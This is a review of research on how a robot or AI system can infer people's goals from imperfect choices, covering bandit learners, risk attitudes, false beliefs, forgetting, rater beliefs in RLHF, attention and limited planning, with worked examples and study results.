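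A person who follows this rule remembers only the last cup. Suppose the four teas are good 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the time. In the long run, the person drinks the best tea only 48 per cent of the time, because they switch after one bad cup. However long they continue, they get on average about 184 fewer good cups in every thousand than if they always drank the best tea.

Proposition 5 of the paper states that with the right robot, this person can do as well as the best possible learner. The person asks for the tea they have just drunk if its reward was 1 and for something else if it was 0, so the robot learns each reward before it serves the next cup. It therefore always knows exactly what a person learning alone would know, and can follow any learning strategy, including the best one.

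Here is how a run might go with a simple robot. It serves the tea with the highest value of (good cups + 1) / (cups + 2) and breaks ties alphabetically.

| Round | Person asks for | Robot infers | Robot serves | Reward (person only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assam | nothing yet | Assam | 0 |
| 2 | Darjeeling | the Assam was bad | Ceylon | 1 |
| 3 | Ceylon | the Ceylon was good | Ceylon | 1 |
| 4 | Ceylon | the Ceylon was good | Ceylon | 0 |
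| 5 | Assam | the Ceylon was bad | Ceylon | 1 |

In round 5, a person acting alone would have gone back to Assam because of one bad cup. The robot keeps count, and two good cups of Ceylon out of three are still better than anything it knows about the other teas. (The best possible learner would also try Darjeeling and Earl Grey on purpose at some point.)

The robot uses each request only as evidence of whether the person liked the last cup, so the person doesn't need a sensible strategy. Chan and colleagues point out that somebody who always asked for one particular arm after a reward of 0 and another after a reward of 1 would be just as easy to help, though they would be hopeless alone.

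The result depends on strict conditions. The person has to react to the tea the robot served, not the one they asked for, and the robot has to know that the person follows the rule. Rewards also have to take only two values. If a cup could be poor, decent or excellent, the robot could not tell which it was from whether the person stayed or switched.

### Results in simulation

Chan and colleagues tested the idea with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise gave 0. For each type of simulated person, they trained a neural network to act as the robot, then measured the average regret over 100,000 games.

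With help, the person who followed win-stay, lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without help. Proposition 5 implies that a perfect robot would have closed this gap, which Chan and colleagues attribute to their approximate training method.

The table shows how much each type of person revealed and how much they gained from a robot that had the right model of them. The middle column is the log probability density that an observer assigned to the true odds after seeing five choices. An observer who had learned nothing would score 0.

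| How the simulated person chooses | Information after five choices | Reward gained from help |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 3.75 |
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks | 0.49 | 2.13 |
| Noisy preference for arms that might turn out well | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Close to the best possible learner (Gittins index) | 0.94 | −0.71 |
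| Knows the odds already but sometimes slips | 1.55 | 1.46 |

The near-perfect learner did worse with help only because the training was imperfect. A robot that copied their choices would have done no harm. With help, their regret was about 3.9, so the person who was much worse at learning alone did slightly better with this kind of robot.

In the last row, the person who already knew the odds revealed more than any of the learners. People who are still learning therefore don't always reveal more than people who already know. The fruit machine is a special case in which knowledge makes a person's choices uninformative.

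The researchers compared 12 strategies, including more and less random versions of two of those in the table, to see how much each revealed in the first five rounds about the best arm and how much regret there was after help. The correlation was −0.82, so people who revealed more tended to have less regret. People who chose less randomly were generally easier to help. The sample is small and many of the strategies are closely related, but the result agrees with what Chan and colleagues proved about communication.

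### Why the suggestions have to carry information

The robot never sees a reward, so it can learn which arm is best only from the person's suggestions. This is why it needs at least the (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits given earlier, for N arms and an error probability of f. Identifying one of N equally likely arms takes log₂ N bits, just as identifying one of four teas takes two yes-or-no questions. A robot that may be wrong some of the time needs less, roughly (1 − f) log₂ N bits, because it needs the full amount only on the share 1 − f of occasions when it has to be right. The final −1 allows for uncertainty about whether this is one of the occasions when it is wrong, which is at most one bit.

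For four teas and a 10 per cent error rate, the formula gives 0.8 bits. This is a loose estimate, and a more careful version of the same calculation gives about 1.4 bits.

Meeting this minimum depends partly on the robot. A person can't convey anything about a tea they have never drunk, so the robot has to serve each one often enough for them to form an opinion. Chan and colleagues conclude that a robot that always serves the tea it currently estimates to be best cannot keep regret as low as possible.

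### When the person's choices take effect

Poor suggestions from a person who follows win-stay, lose-shift need not do harm, because the robot doesn't have to carry them out. Chan and colleagues also tried two versions of the game in which the robot sees the person's choice only when the person actually pulls an arm, so poor choices take effect. In one, the person and the robot take turns pulling an arm. In the other, the robot starts each round by either pulling an arm itself or letting the person pull one.

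Win-stay, lose-shift has a smaller advantage in these games. After a bad cup of the best tea, the person now switches to a worse one and has to drink it, so reporting the bad cup lowers their reward. Help still reduced people's regret, and less random people were still easier to help, but a strategy used only to communicate no longer made sense.

When the robot went first, it learned to divide the game into three stages. It began by pulling every arm about equally often, to give the person a good sample. Then it watched what they chose, and for the remaining rounds it pulled the arm they seemed to prefer. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the odds skipped the first stage, since that person had nothing to learn.

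### How closely people follow the rule

People follow win-stay, lose-shift only loosely. One of the models of human choice in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026) is a noisy version of this rule, in which a person breaks the rule with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and good and bad rewards are equally common, each choice between two options conveys about 0.53 bits about the last reward, compared with 1 bit without noise.

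The people in *Examining neuroanatomical correlates of win-stay, lose-shift behaviour* (2025) were much noisier. On average, 851 participants repeated a choice after 54 per cent of wins and switched after 44 per cent of losses. This means they repeated a choice slightly more often after a loss (56 per cent) than after a win, so a robot that knew only these averages would learn almost nothing from seeing a choice repeated. But individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 to 20 percentage points, so a robot that knew one person's habits might learn more.

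In *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, the larger the last reward, the more likely participants were to repeat the choice that had produced it. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) found that the simplest version of the rule fitted people's choices less well than a version in which the tendencies to stay and to switch change with experience. An observer can therefore learn about hidden rewards from repetitions and switches, but how much depends heavily on the task and the person.

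### People and machines learning together

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested teams that included real people, but with the roles reversed. Fifty-two participants recruited online played a game with six slot machines and 30 pulls. In each round, they named a machine, saw which one the computer recommended, and then chose freely. Both the participant and the computer could learn from the payouts.

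The researchers used four learning programs:

- Two of them mixed random choices with choosing the machine that had the best average so far. One chose at random 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent.
- An *upper confidence bound* program added a bonus to each machine's average, which was larger for machines it had tried less.
- A modified version of that program gradually reduced the bonus to zero by the last pull.

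Working alone, people had an average regret of 23. The upper confidence bound program also had a regret of 23, its modified version 22, and the two more random programs 36 and 40. Only the modified version improved people's results, and together they did better than either did alone. A program that did well alone was not necessarily a good partner. The ordinary and modified upper confidence bound programs differed by only 1 point alone, but teams with the ordinary one had 6 points more regret. Those teams did no better than teams with the 10-per-cent-random program, which alone had 13 points more regret than the ordinary program.

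People changed their minds on seeing a recommendation only about once in 30 pulls, but the recommendations affected their later choices. Without help, people took 5.4 pulls on average to choose what the modified program would have recommended, compared with fewer than two when they could see its recommendations.

Participants also seemed to do best with a program that explored the way they did. Of the 21 who tried nearly everything and then settled down, 57 per cent got their best score with the modified program. Of the 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate, only 16 per cent did, while 39 per cent did best with the 10-per-cent-random program. Pandya and colleagues sorted people into these groups by hand after seeing their choices, so this finding needs a new test. The study supports the general claim that the best learner is not always the best teammate. It doesn't test whether people can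 convey hidden rewards to a robot, because the computer didn't rely on people for that information.

### Reading the moment when someone gives up

A robot that only watches can't make sure the person gives every tea a fair trial, but it can still learn from how long they keep trying each one. Someone who abandons Earl Grey after two cups probably likes it less than a tea they kept trying for a month. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a method for estimating, from a single learner's choices, how much worse each option is than the best one.

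The simplest case is a learner who tries all the remaining arms in turn and drops one when its average has fallen clearly behind the leader's. "Clearly" depends on how much evidence there is. With T rounds in total and n tries of each arm, a standard version of the rule drops an arm when it is behind by

2 √(2 ln T / n)

The required difference shrinks as n grows, so the time at which the learner drops an arm shows roughly how much worse it was than the best one. In a game of 10,000 rounds, an arm that lasts about 295 tries is about 0.5 worse than the best, and one that lasts 1,180 tries is about 0.25 worse. An expert who never tried either arm would have shown only that both were worse. Guo and colleagues extend the method to learners who use upper confidence bounds, who have a last return to each arm rather than a single moment of elimination.

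The error of the estimate provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner tries the arm. An observer who could see the rewards would do little better. The observer therefore learns more from a learner who wastes more pulls on bad arms. With two arms, halving the error takes about four times as much regret. Efficient learners are slow to reveal how bad their rejected options are, because they try a bad arm a number of times that grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds. Extending the game from a thousand rounds to a million therefore reduces the smallest achievable error by only about 30 per cent.

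Simulations, including some based on real data on battery-charging protocols, agreed with the theory. The estimates for 20 protocols improved as the simulated experiment went on. Options much worse than the best were harder to estimate than options close to the best, because the learner stopped trying them sooner.

The method requires the observer to know which learning rule the person follows. Guo and colleagues give an example of a learner for whom no method could work. This learner chooses at random for a while, then commits permanently to whichever arm had the best average. The learner's average regret falls to zero, but the choices made during the trial period don't depend on the rewards, so the observer learns only which arm had the best average.

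### Learners in longer tasks

Giles and Chan went beyond bandits to tasks in which each action affects what the person can do next. In one, they designed four reward functions that all lead to the same Boltzmann policy. A robot watching someone who already knew the task would keep assigning each function a probability of 25 per cent, however long it watched. When it watched a simulated learner with β = 5, the probability it assigned to the true reward function approached 100 per cent over 500 attempts.

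The four reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the end, but they give different rewards along the way. A learner's early estimates, and therefore their early choices, depend on those rewards. The robot could use this because it had the learner's update rule and starting estimates, which were all zero. It would not have that information about a real person.

In a small grid of slippery ice with 25 possible goals, the learner was more informative than the informed person when both were quite random (β = 2), and less informative when both were more consistent (β = 10). In randomly generated tasks, a learner revealed less per attempt than an informed person, but more in total. Giles and Chan suggest that the informed person's attempts keep giving evidence on the same question, while the learner's changes of behaviour give evidence on many different ones.

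The robot's model of learning only had to be roughly right. In the grid, learners differed, on a scale from 0 to 1, in how much they judged an action by all the rewards that followed rather than by their own estimate of what came next. When the true setting was 0.5, robots that assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still raised the probability they gave the true goal from 4 per cent to at least 20 per cent. A robot that assumed the learner already knew the task barely raised it above 4 per cent.

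Researchers often let people practise before recording their demonstrations. Giles and Chan note that this makes sense if the robot will assume that people's behaviour doesn't change. But it also discards the attempts that could be most useful to a robot that models how people learn.

### Knowing only that the person learns well

A robot may know that someone is learning successfully without knowing what rule they follow. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what the robot can infer in that case. It sees one learner's actions but none of the rewards, and has to predict the reward function as it goes along. The paper contains proofs for both bandits and longer tasks, but no experiments.

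The paper first considers a *no-regret* learner, meaning anyone whose average regret per round falls to zero. The robot can learn what this person likes best by predicting that their last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these predictions adds at most 1 to the learner's own total regret in a bandit, and at most 1 per state in longer tasks.

But no method is guaranteed to find out how much the person likes the other options. Someone who drinks Assam from the first day and never tries anything else has no regret if Assam is the only tea they like, and none if they like all four equally. Whichever reward function the robot predicts, it will be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and watching for longer won't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the robot's average error need not shrink at all. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' positive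 result, because the observer in that result knows the learning rule and the robot here doesn't.

The paper's other model is a Boltzmann learner. This person chooses noisily according to their current estimates, which gradually approach the true rewards. Here the robot can recover the strength of each preference by counting choices. If p(a) is the share of choices that went to option a, its estimate is

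R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options)

plus a constant that is the same for every option. If the person chose Assam 73 times out of a hundred and Ceylon 27 times, with β = 1, the estimated difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error falls towards zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough. If the learner's total error grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, the robot's grows only slightly faster, in proportion to √(T log T).

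In this guarantee, the noise that remains after the person has learned reveals how strong their preferences are, as it did for the Boltzmann planner who knew their goal all along. The guarantee doesn't show that learning itself is informative, because the robot ignores the order of the choices and treats early mistakes as errors whose effect on the average shrinks over time. With a fixed β, the person keeps choosing worse options some of the time, and so keeps losing reward. The guarantee is also weak for options they rarely choose, and it applies only after they have tried every option.

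Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a robot could also come to match a Boltzmann learner's choice probabilities efficiently. They don't know whether their results hold when rewards vary at random, as with a tea that is good on some days and not on others.

### What the learner believes so far

While someone is still learning, their choices depend on their current beliefs about the options, and those beliefs may be wrong. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to recover the learner's beliefs instead of the true rewards. They study learners who choose an option more often the better it seems and the less certain they are about it. An observer who knows how uncertain the learner was at the start and how much the rewards vary can work out the learner's current uncertainty from the number of times they have tried each option. The observer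 can then use how often the learner chooses each option to calculate how much better the learner thinks one is than another.

An observer can best infer how much a learner prefers one option from how often they choose it while the learner is still undecided. Suppose there are two teas and the learner's uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 0.2. In one version of the model, choosing the first tea 60 per cent of the time means the learner thinks it is better by about 0.10. If the observer's figure for the choice rate is wrong by one percentage point, its estimate of the difference changes by only 0.01. If the learner chooses the first tea 99 per cent of the time, the same mistake changes the estimate by about 0.11. The observer also needs many choices made under the same beliefs to measure the rate. Petriconi and colleagues suggest having learners update their beliefs only after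 a batch of choices, but larger batches slow down learning.

In simulations with four arms, learners soon mostly chose one, and the share of rounds from which the observer could learn anything fell towards zero. The observer's estimates also describe only the learner's opinion. If someone gave up on Earl Grey after two unlucky cups, the observer will correctly infer that they think poorly of it, but only more cups could show whether that opinion is right.

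## Attitudes to risk, false beliefs and limited planning

Many suboptimal choices have a cause that a robot can include in its model of the person. The person may dislike risk, have the facts wrong, or stop planning too soon. For example, someone who gives up on Earl Grey after two unlucky cups is choosing sensibly, given a wrong opinion of the tea. A robot that models the cause can often learn about the person's goal from choices it would otherwise treat as noise.

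### A certain $100 or a likely $130

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100.

If reward is simply money, the noisily rational model can't account for this. It gives the gamble a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4β)), which is one half when β is 0 and higher for any larger β, so noise can never make the better option the less likely choice. If one person takes the $100 once, that may be chance. If 80 people out of 100 take it, the robot's model must be missing something, because even coin tosses would produce a majority that large less than once in a billion tries.

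People may really prefer the certain option. Suppose someone judges the odds correctly but values $130 only 1.2 times as much as $100. To them, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times as much as the certain $100, so taking the $100 is rational. It is also rational for someone who would be so upset at ending up with nothing that the gamble isn't worth it.

The other possibility is that people misjudge the odds. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount, but treats an 80 per cent chance as if it were 61 per cent, will value the gamble at about 0.61 × $130 = $79, less than the certain $100. With the correct odds, they would value it at $104.

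A robot choosing on someone's behalf should take the $100 for the person who prefers certainty and the gamble for the person who misjudges the odds. It could also explain the odds and let them choose again. The two people's behaviour may not show which is which, but a robot that only has to predict their choices can treat them alike.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Kwon and colleagues model such choices with cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose under risk. The theory transforms both rewards and probabilities:

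v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^η for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When α is below 1, an extra dollar matters less the more a person already stands to gain. When λ is above 1, losses matter more than gains of the same size. When γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The simulated person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using these transformed values instead of the true expected reward.

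Tversky and Kahneman estimated α and η at 0.88, λ at 2.25, and γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these estimates, a certain $100 has a value of 57.5 and the gamble has a value of 44.0, so we should expect most people to take the $100.

The theory allows both explanations of the choice. A robot could treat α as part of the person's reward function, since it may describe how much they value money, and γ as part of the planner, since it distorts the odds. The robot can't learn which of these numbers to respect and which to correct just by fitting the formula to someone's choices.

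### Yellow lights and towers of cups

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and incur a different fine. Most people stopped when the light had a 95 per cent chance of turning red, which was the better choice, but most also stopped when the chance was only 5 per cent and accelerating was better. When the two options were far apart in value, people chose the better one 93 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply careless.

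A 5 per cent chance of a $500 fine costs $25 on average. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a driver would pay more than $40 to avoid that risk. The prospect-theory model fitted the drivers' choices much better than the noisily rational model when the light rarely turned red, and the two models fitted about equally well when it usually did.

In a second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed four times in five, so it averaged 21. In preliminary studies described by the Stanford AI Lab, people chose the stable tower 84 per cent of the time. Kwon and colleagues then ran an online study with 50 people and scored each model by the logarithm of the gap between predicted and actual choice rates, so lower scores are better. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7. The noisily rational model scored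 −1.3, about the same as predicting an even split when 84 per cent of people choose one option.

This difference is less impressive than it looks, because Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, and a model with six adjustable numbers can match a single percentage almost perfectly. Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates would have predicted the wrong tower. They exaggerate the 20 per cent chance of success, which gives the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Setting α to 0.8, with no distortion of probabilities, would explain why people prefer both the stable tower and the certain $100. The study is good evidence that people don't maximise expected points, but it doesn't show that they misjudge the odds.

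Kwon and colleagues also had ten people build towers with a real robot arm. The participants chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it predicted that they would build the unstable one and often reached for a cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the person and robot finished sooner and the arm moved less far. To help them, the robot only had to predict which tower people would build and didn't need to know why they chose it.

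The reason for a person's risky choices matters more when a robot learns a reward function from them. Suppose someone treats a 1 per cent chance of a collision as if it were 5 per cent. A robot that assumes the person judges the odds correctly will conclude that they consider collisions five times as bad as they do. The error does no harm while the chance stays at 1 per cent, but it makes the robot much too cautious when a collision is likely and the person judges the odds more accurately.

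Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated this problem with a robot moving among pedestrians. When simulated users followed prospect theory, a robot that estimated both their attitude to risk and their reward function had much lower regret than one that assumed they maximised expected reward. When users did maximise expected reward, the simpler robot did better because it had fewer numbers to estimate. They measured regret against the user's own choice, which assumes that the robot should respect the user's attitude to risk. They have not yet tested the method on people.

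People's attitudes to risk can be inferred even from noisy choices. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates people who judge options by measures such as the average of the worst outcomes. Even when they chose the best option by their own measure only 60 per cent of the time, an algorithm could provisionally identify the measure after about 100 choices. If the true measure wasn't among the algorithm's candidates, the algorithm selected a similar one.

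### Walking to a closed café

A person walks past an open tea shop to a café that has closed for the day. They get no drink, so the choice was suboptimal, but it suggests that they wanted coffee and thought the café was open.

The robot has to consider a person's goals and beliefs together to learn about both. Suppose the person is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and equally likely to think the café is open or know it is closed. Someone who wants coffee and thinks the café is open walks there 90 per cent of the time, and anyone else does so 10 per cent of the time. After seeing the person walk there, the robot is 83 per cent sure that they want coffee and equally sure that they thought the café was open. If the robot had assumed that the person knew the café was closed, the walk would have been equally unlikely under both goals, and the robot would have learned nothing about which drink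 they wanted.

The two conclusions depend on each other. If the robot later learns that the person knew the café was closed, the probability it assigns to the person wanting coffee falls back to 50 per cent.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, combine false beliefs with temptation. Their simulated people divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and a step of one day, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to preferring the $100 when day 30 arrives.

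A *naive* person doesn't expect to change their mind. In one of the paper's examples, such a person passes up a nearby doughnut shop and heads for a vegetarian café, but gives in at another branch of the doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the first branch is 2 steps from the start, the second is 3, and the café is 5, with the second branch on the way. Doughnuts are worth 10, the café is worth V, and k is 1. Setting off for the café means V/6 is greater than 10/3, so V is above 20. Stopping at the second branch means 10 is greater than V/3, so V is below 30. These choices show that the café is worth between two and three times as much to the person as the doughnuts. A consistent planner who went straight to the café would have shown only that it was worth more.

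A *sophisticated* person expects to be tempted, so they avoid the second branch by taking a longer route to the café. But if that route also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, the person may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues asked participants to explain the longer route without telling them what the person knew. Participants suggested false beliefs more often than temptation, and the model also ranked false beliefs higher. It ranked temptation low because, as in the example above, temptation explains the route only for a narrow range of values.

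In the paper's final experiment, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59 per cent that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 judges agreed. The margin of error on the judges' figure was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. Still, they didn't simply infer that the walker preferred the more frequent choice, as a model without temptation does. The walker was fictional, so the experiment measures the model's agreement with the judges, not its accuracy.

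### Forgetting

People can also hold false beliefs because their memory of a fact has faded. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model people who act sensibly on faulty memories. They give the example of someone who looks for a misplaced phone in the wrong places because the memory of where it was has faded.

In the test, a simulated person sees an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and then has to find the matching object at the end of one of the two arms. At every step, they may forget what they saw. Someone with a perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. If the chance of forgetting is 40 per cent, they look for longer before leaving, and if it is 70 per cent, they go back to check. Someone who forgets immediately doesn't look and just guesses.

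The robot was given the goal and had to infer the chance of forgetting and the person's current beliefs. After 100 steps, its average error in the chance of forgetting was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the improvement in the first 20 to 30 steps. The test was fairly easy because the chance of forgetting had only 11 possible values and the robot was also given the maze and the way memory decayed.

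Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It gave no help to people with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful people which way to turn, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately. An assistant that treated every wrong turn as random error would have had no reason to choose between these kinds of help.

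### What raters believe about an AI system

People who train AI systems can have false beliefs about those systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs or actions, and the system learns from their preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) ask what raters assume about a system's abilities when they make these comparisons.

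In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who thinks it is clumsy will prefer the inland road, even if both want exactly the same things. If the car is clumsy, training it on the first rater's preference could make it drive off the cliff.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a small grid with cliffs, where the system sometimes took a random action. The table gives the system's average reward after training, depending on how often the simulated rater thought it acted at random.

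| Rater's belief | Never random | Really 10% random | Really 30% random | Really 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was a system that acted at random 10 per cent of the time, which did better when the rater believed it never acted at random. Dandekar and colleagues also prove, for a simple case with noiseless preferences, that an error of δ in the estimated value of one action can cause a loss of at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor.

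To test whether real raters' beliefs matter, the researchers showed some participants a video of a self-driving car doing well and others a video of it crashing, while a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The researchers also excluded many of the 259 participants, mostly for failing quality checks, and kept only answers given with extreme confidence. The experiment gives some evidence that beliefs affect ratings, but it can't show how much they do so in ordinary training.

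Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the system currently does. Another approach is to model the raters' beliefs and correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out the mathematics of this approach for raters who see only part of what a system did. Many models of a rater's beliefs can fit the same feedback, including a trivial one that nobody could specify without already knowing the true goal. The designer therefore needs to know something about the rater's beliefs independently of the feedback.

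### Uncertainty and attention

Someone who doesn't know all the facts can reveal more about their goal than someone who does, even if they make no mistake. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly reliable test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller. But if the traveller has symptoms and there is no test result, the decision shows how the official weighs public health against personal freedom.

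They study an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability of a heart attack, c the loss from treating someone unnecessarily, and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has one of q(1 − c), so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor who starts treating when the probability reaches 10 per cent considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

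An observer can find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 370 decisions are enough to locate c to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the error takes only about twice as many decisions. If every diagnosis is certain, no number of decisions will reveal c.

A doctor who ignores some of the test results will treat the wrong patients, but Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who knows which information the doctor uses can still recover c. Under some further conditions, the observer can do this without that knowledge. The observer can then recommend better decisions that serve the doctor's own priorities, instead of copying the doctor's mistakes.

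People may ignore information because checking it takes effort. The theory of *rational inattention* assumes that they weigh this effort against the benefit of a better choice. Suppose a shopper knows that one of two jars is better value by £1 but doesn't know which. Guessing loses 50p on average, so they should read the labels if avoiding the effort is worth less than 50p to them. If they read the labels when the difference is £1 but guess when it is 40p, avoiding the effort must be worth between 20p and 50p. We can therefore learn from their choices how much they dislike reading labels, and we shouldn't take a wrong guess as a sign that they like poor value.

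Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes how an observer can test whether someone's choices fit this theory and, if they do, work out which combinations of preferences and attention costs would explain them. The result is usually a range rather than a single estimate. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) applies this approach to groups of YouTube users, treating their comments as choices made with limited attention.

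Attention also affects how people plan. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, suggest that someone used to driving in southern California may overlook ice. In their simulation, a driver plans using only some of the objects in view. Each object takes effort to keep in mind, and the driver may also be biased towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over one patch but avoids another, while a driver with a strong bias drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars.

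Banerjee and colleagues tried to recover these biases from 125 drives by each of 1,000 simulated drivers. They estimated a bias towards ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a bias towards ignoring parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually notice one despite the bias, so the bias rarely affects what they do. They also found that standard inverse reinforcement learning can fail to reproduce the behaviour of drivers with limited attention. The driver's goal was known in these tests, so they don't measure how well an observer can infer attention and goals together.

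### Plans that fail

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze in which a person has to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. A person who uses a key too early may never reach the gem they want.

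A Boltzmann robot has trouble with this kind of failure because it assumes the person has worked out the value of every move in advance and occasionally slips. In an example from *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), someone who wants the red gem uses a key on the first of two doors and then can't open the second. As soon as the first door opened, people watching could tell that the person wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann robot shifted its confidence from red to yellow, because yellow was the only gem the person could still reach.

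Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model a person who plans a few moves, carries them out, and then plans again. The person considers a random number of possibilities each time, favouring moves that seem to bring the goal closer. The robot simulates many such people with different goals and plans, keeps those whose actions match what it has seen, and extends their plans as it sees more. It can therefore recognise a failed plan as a sensible attempt by someone who didn't look far enough ahead.

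On ten recorded runs through the maze, this robot's inferences correlated at 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann robot. In a larger set of simulated runs, it identified the right gem 74 per cent of the time after seeing a quarter of the run, against 44 per cent for the Boltzmann robot. After three quarters, the Boltzmann robot was ahead by 80 per cent to 74. But the Boltzmann robot had access to the complete runs when it calculated its policies, an advantage no robot would have in practice.

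Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their robot on runs by five real people. After three quarters of a run, it identified the right goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent of the time in a game where people spelled one of five words with blocks. Random guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time in the maze and 20 per cent in the word game.

Limited planning didn't consistently make goals easier or harder to infer. In the maze, the robot correctly inferred the goals of 80 per cent of simulated optimal planners and 73 per cent of limited ones. In the spelling game, the figures were 80 and 87 per cent. The robot assumed limited planning in every case, which may have made it less accurate with the optimal planners.

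Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to include two other kinds of mistake. A person may briefly confuse the goal, as when someone spelling "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer", or may make a move they didn't intend. How long a mistake lasts can help an observer tell which kind it was. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have moved without thinking, but someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably forgot to include the keys in their plan.

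In the maze, the extended model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 human observers. Models that allowed only for unintended moves agreed with the observers slightly better when the mistakes were unintended moves, but much worse when the mistakes came from bad planning.

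## When the person's own choice beats the robot's optimum

A robot that misunderstands why someone makes mistakes can misjudge their goal. If it then acts on that mistaken goal, the person may have been better off choosing for themselves. But if the robot's model of the person is correct and it sees their choice before acting, as in the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, the policy it picks can't do worse on average than copying that choice, because copying is always an option.

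Suppose 90 per cent of the people who use a drinks machine want coffee and the rest want tea, and people press the right button 80 per cent of the time. When a new customer presses "tea", the chance that they want tea is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31 per cent. The best policy for a first order is therefore to serve coffee whichever button the customer presses. This is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for serving the drink selected.

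The guarantee holds only on average. An obedient machine would serve tea to customers who want it 80 per cent of the time, but the optimising machine would never serve it on a first order. The guarantee also depends on the machine's figures being accurate. If only 60 per cent of customers want coffee and the machine's estimate is still 90 per cent, it serves the right drink 60 per cent of the time and would do better to obey.

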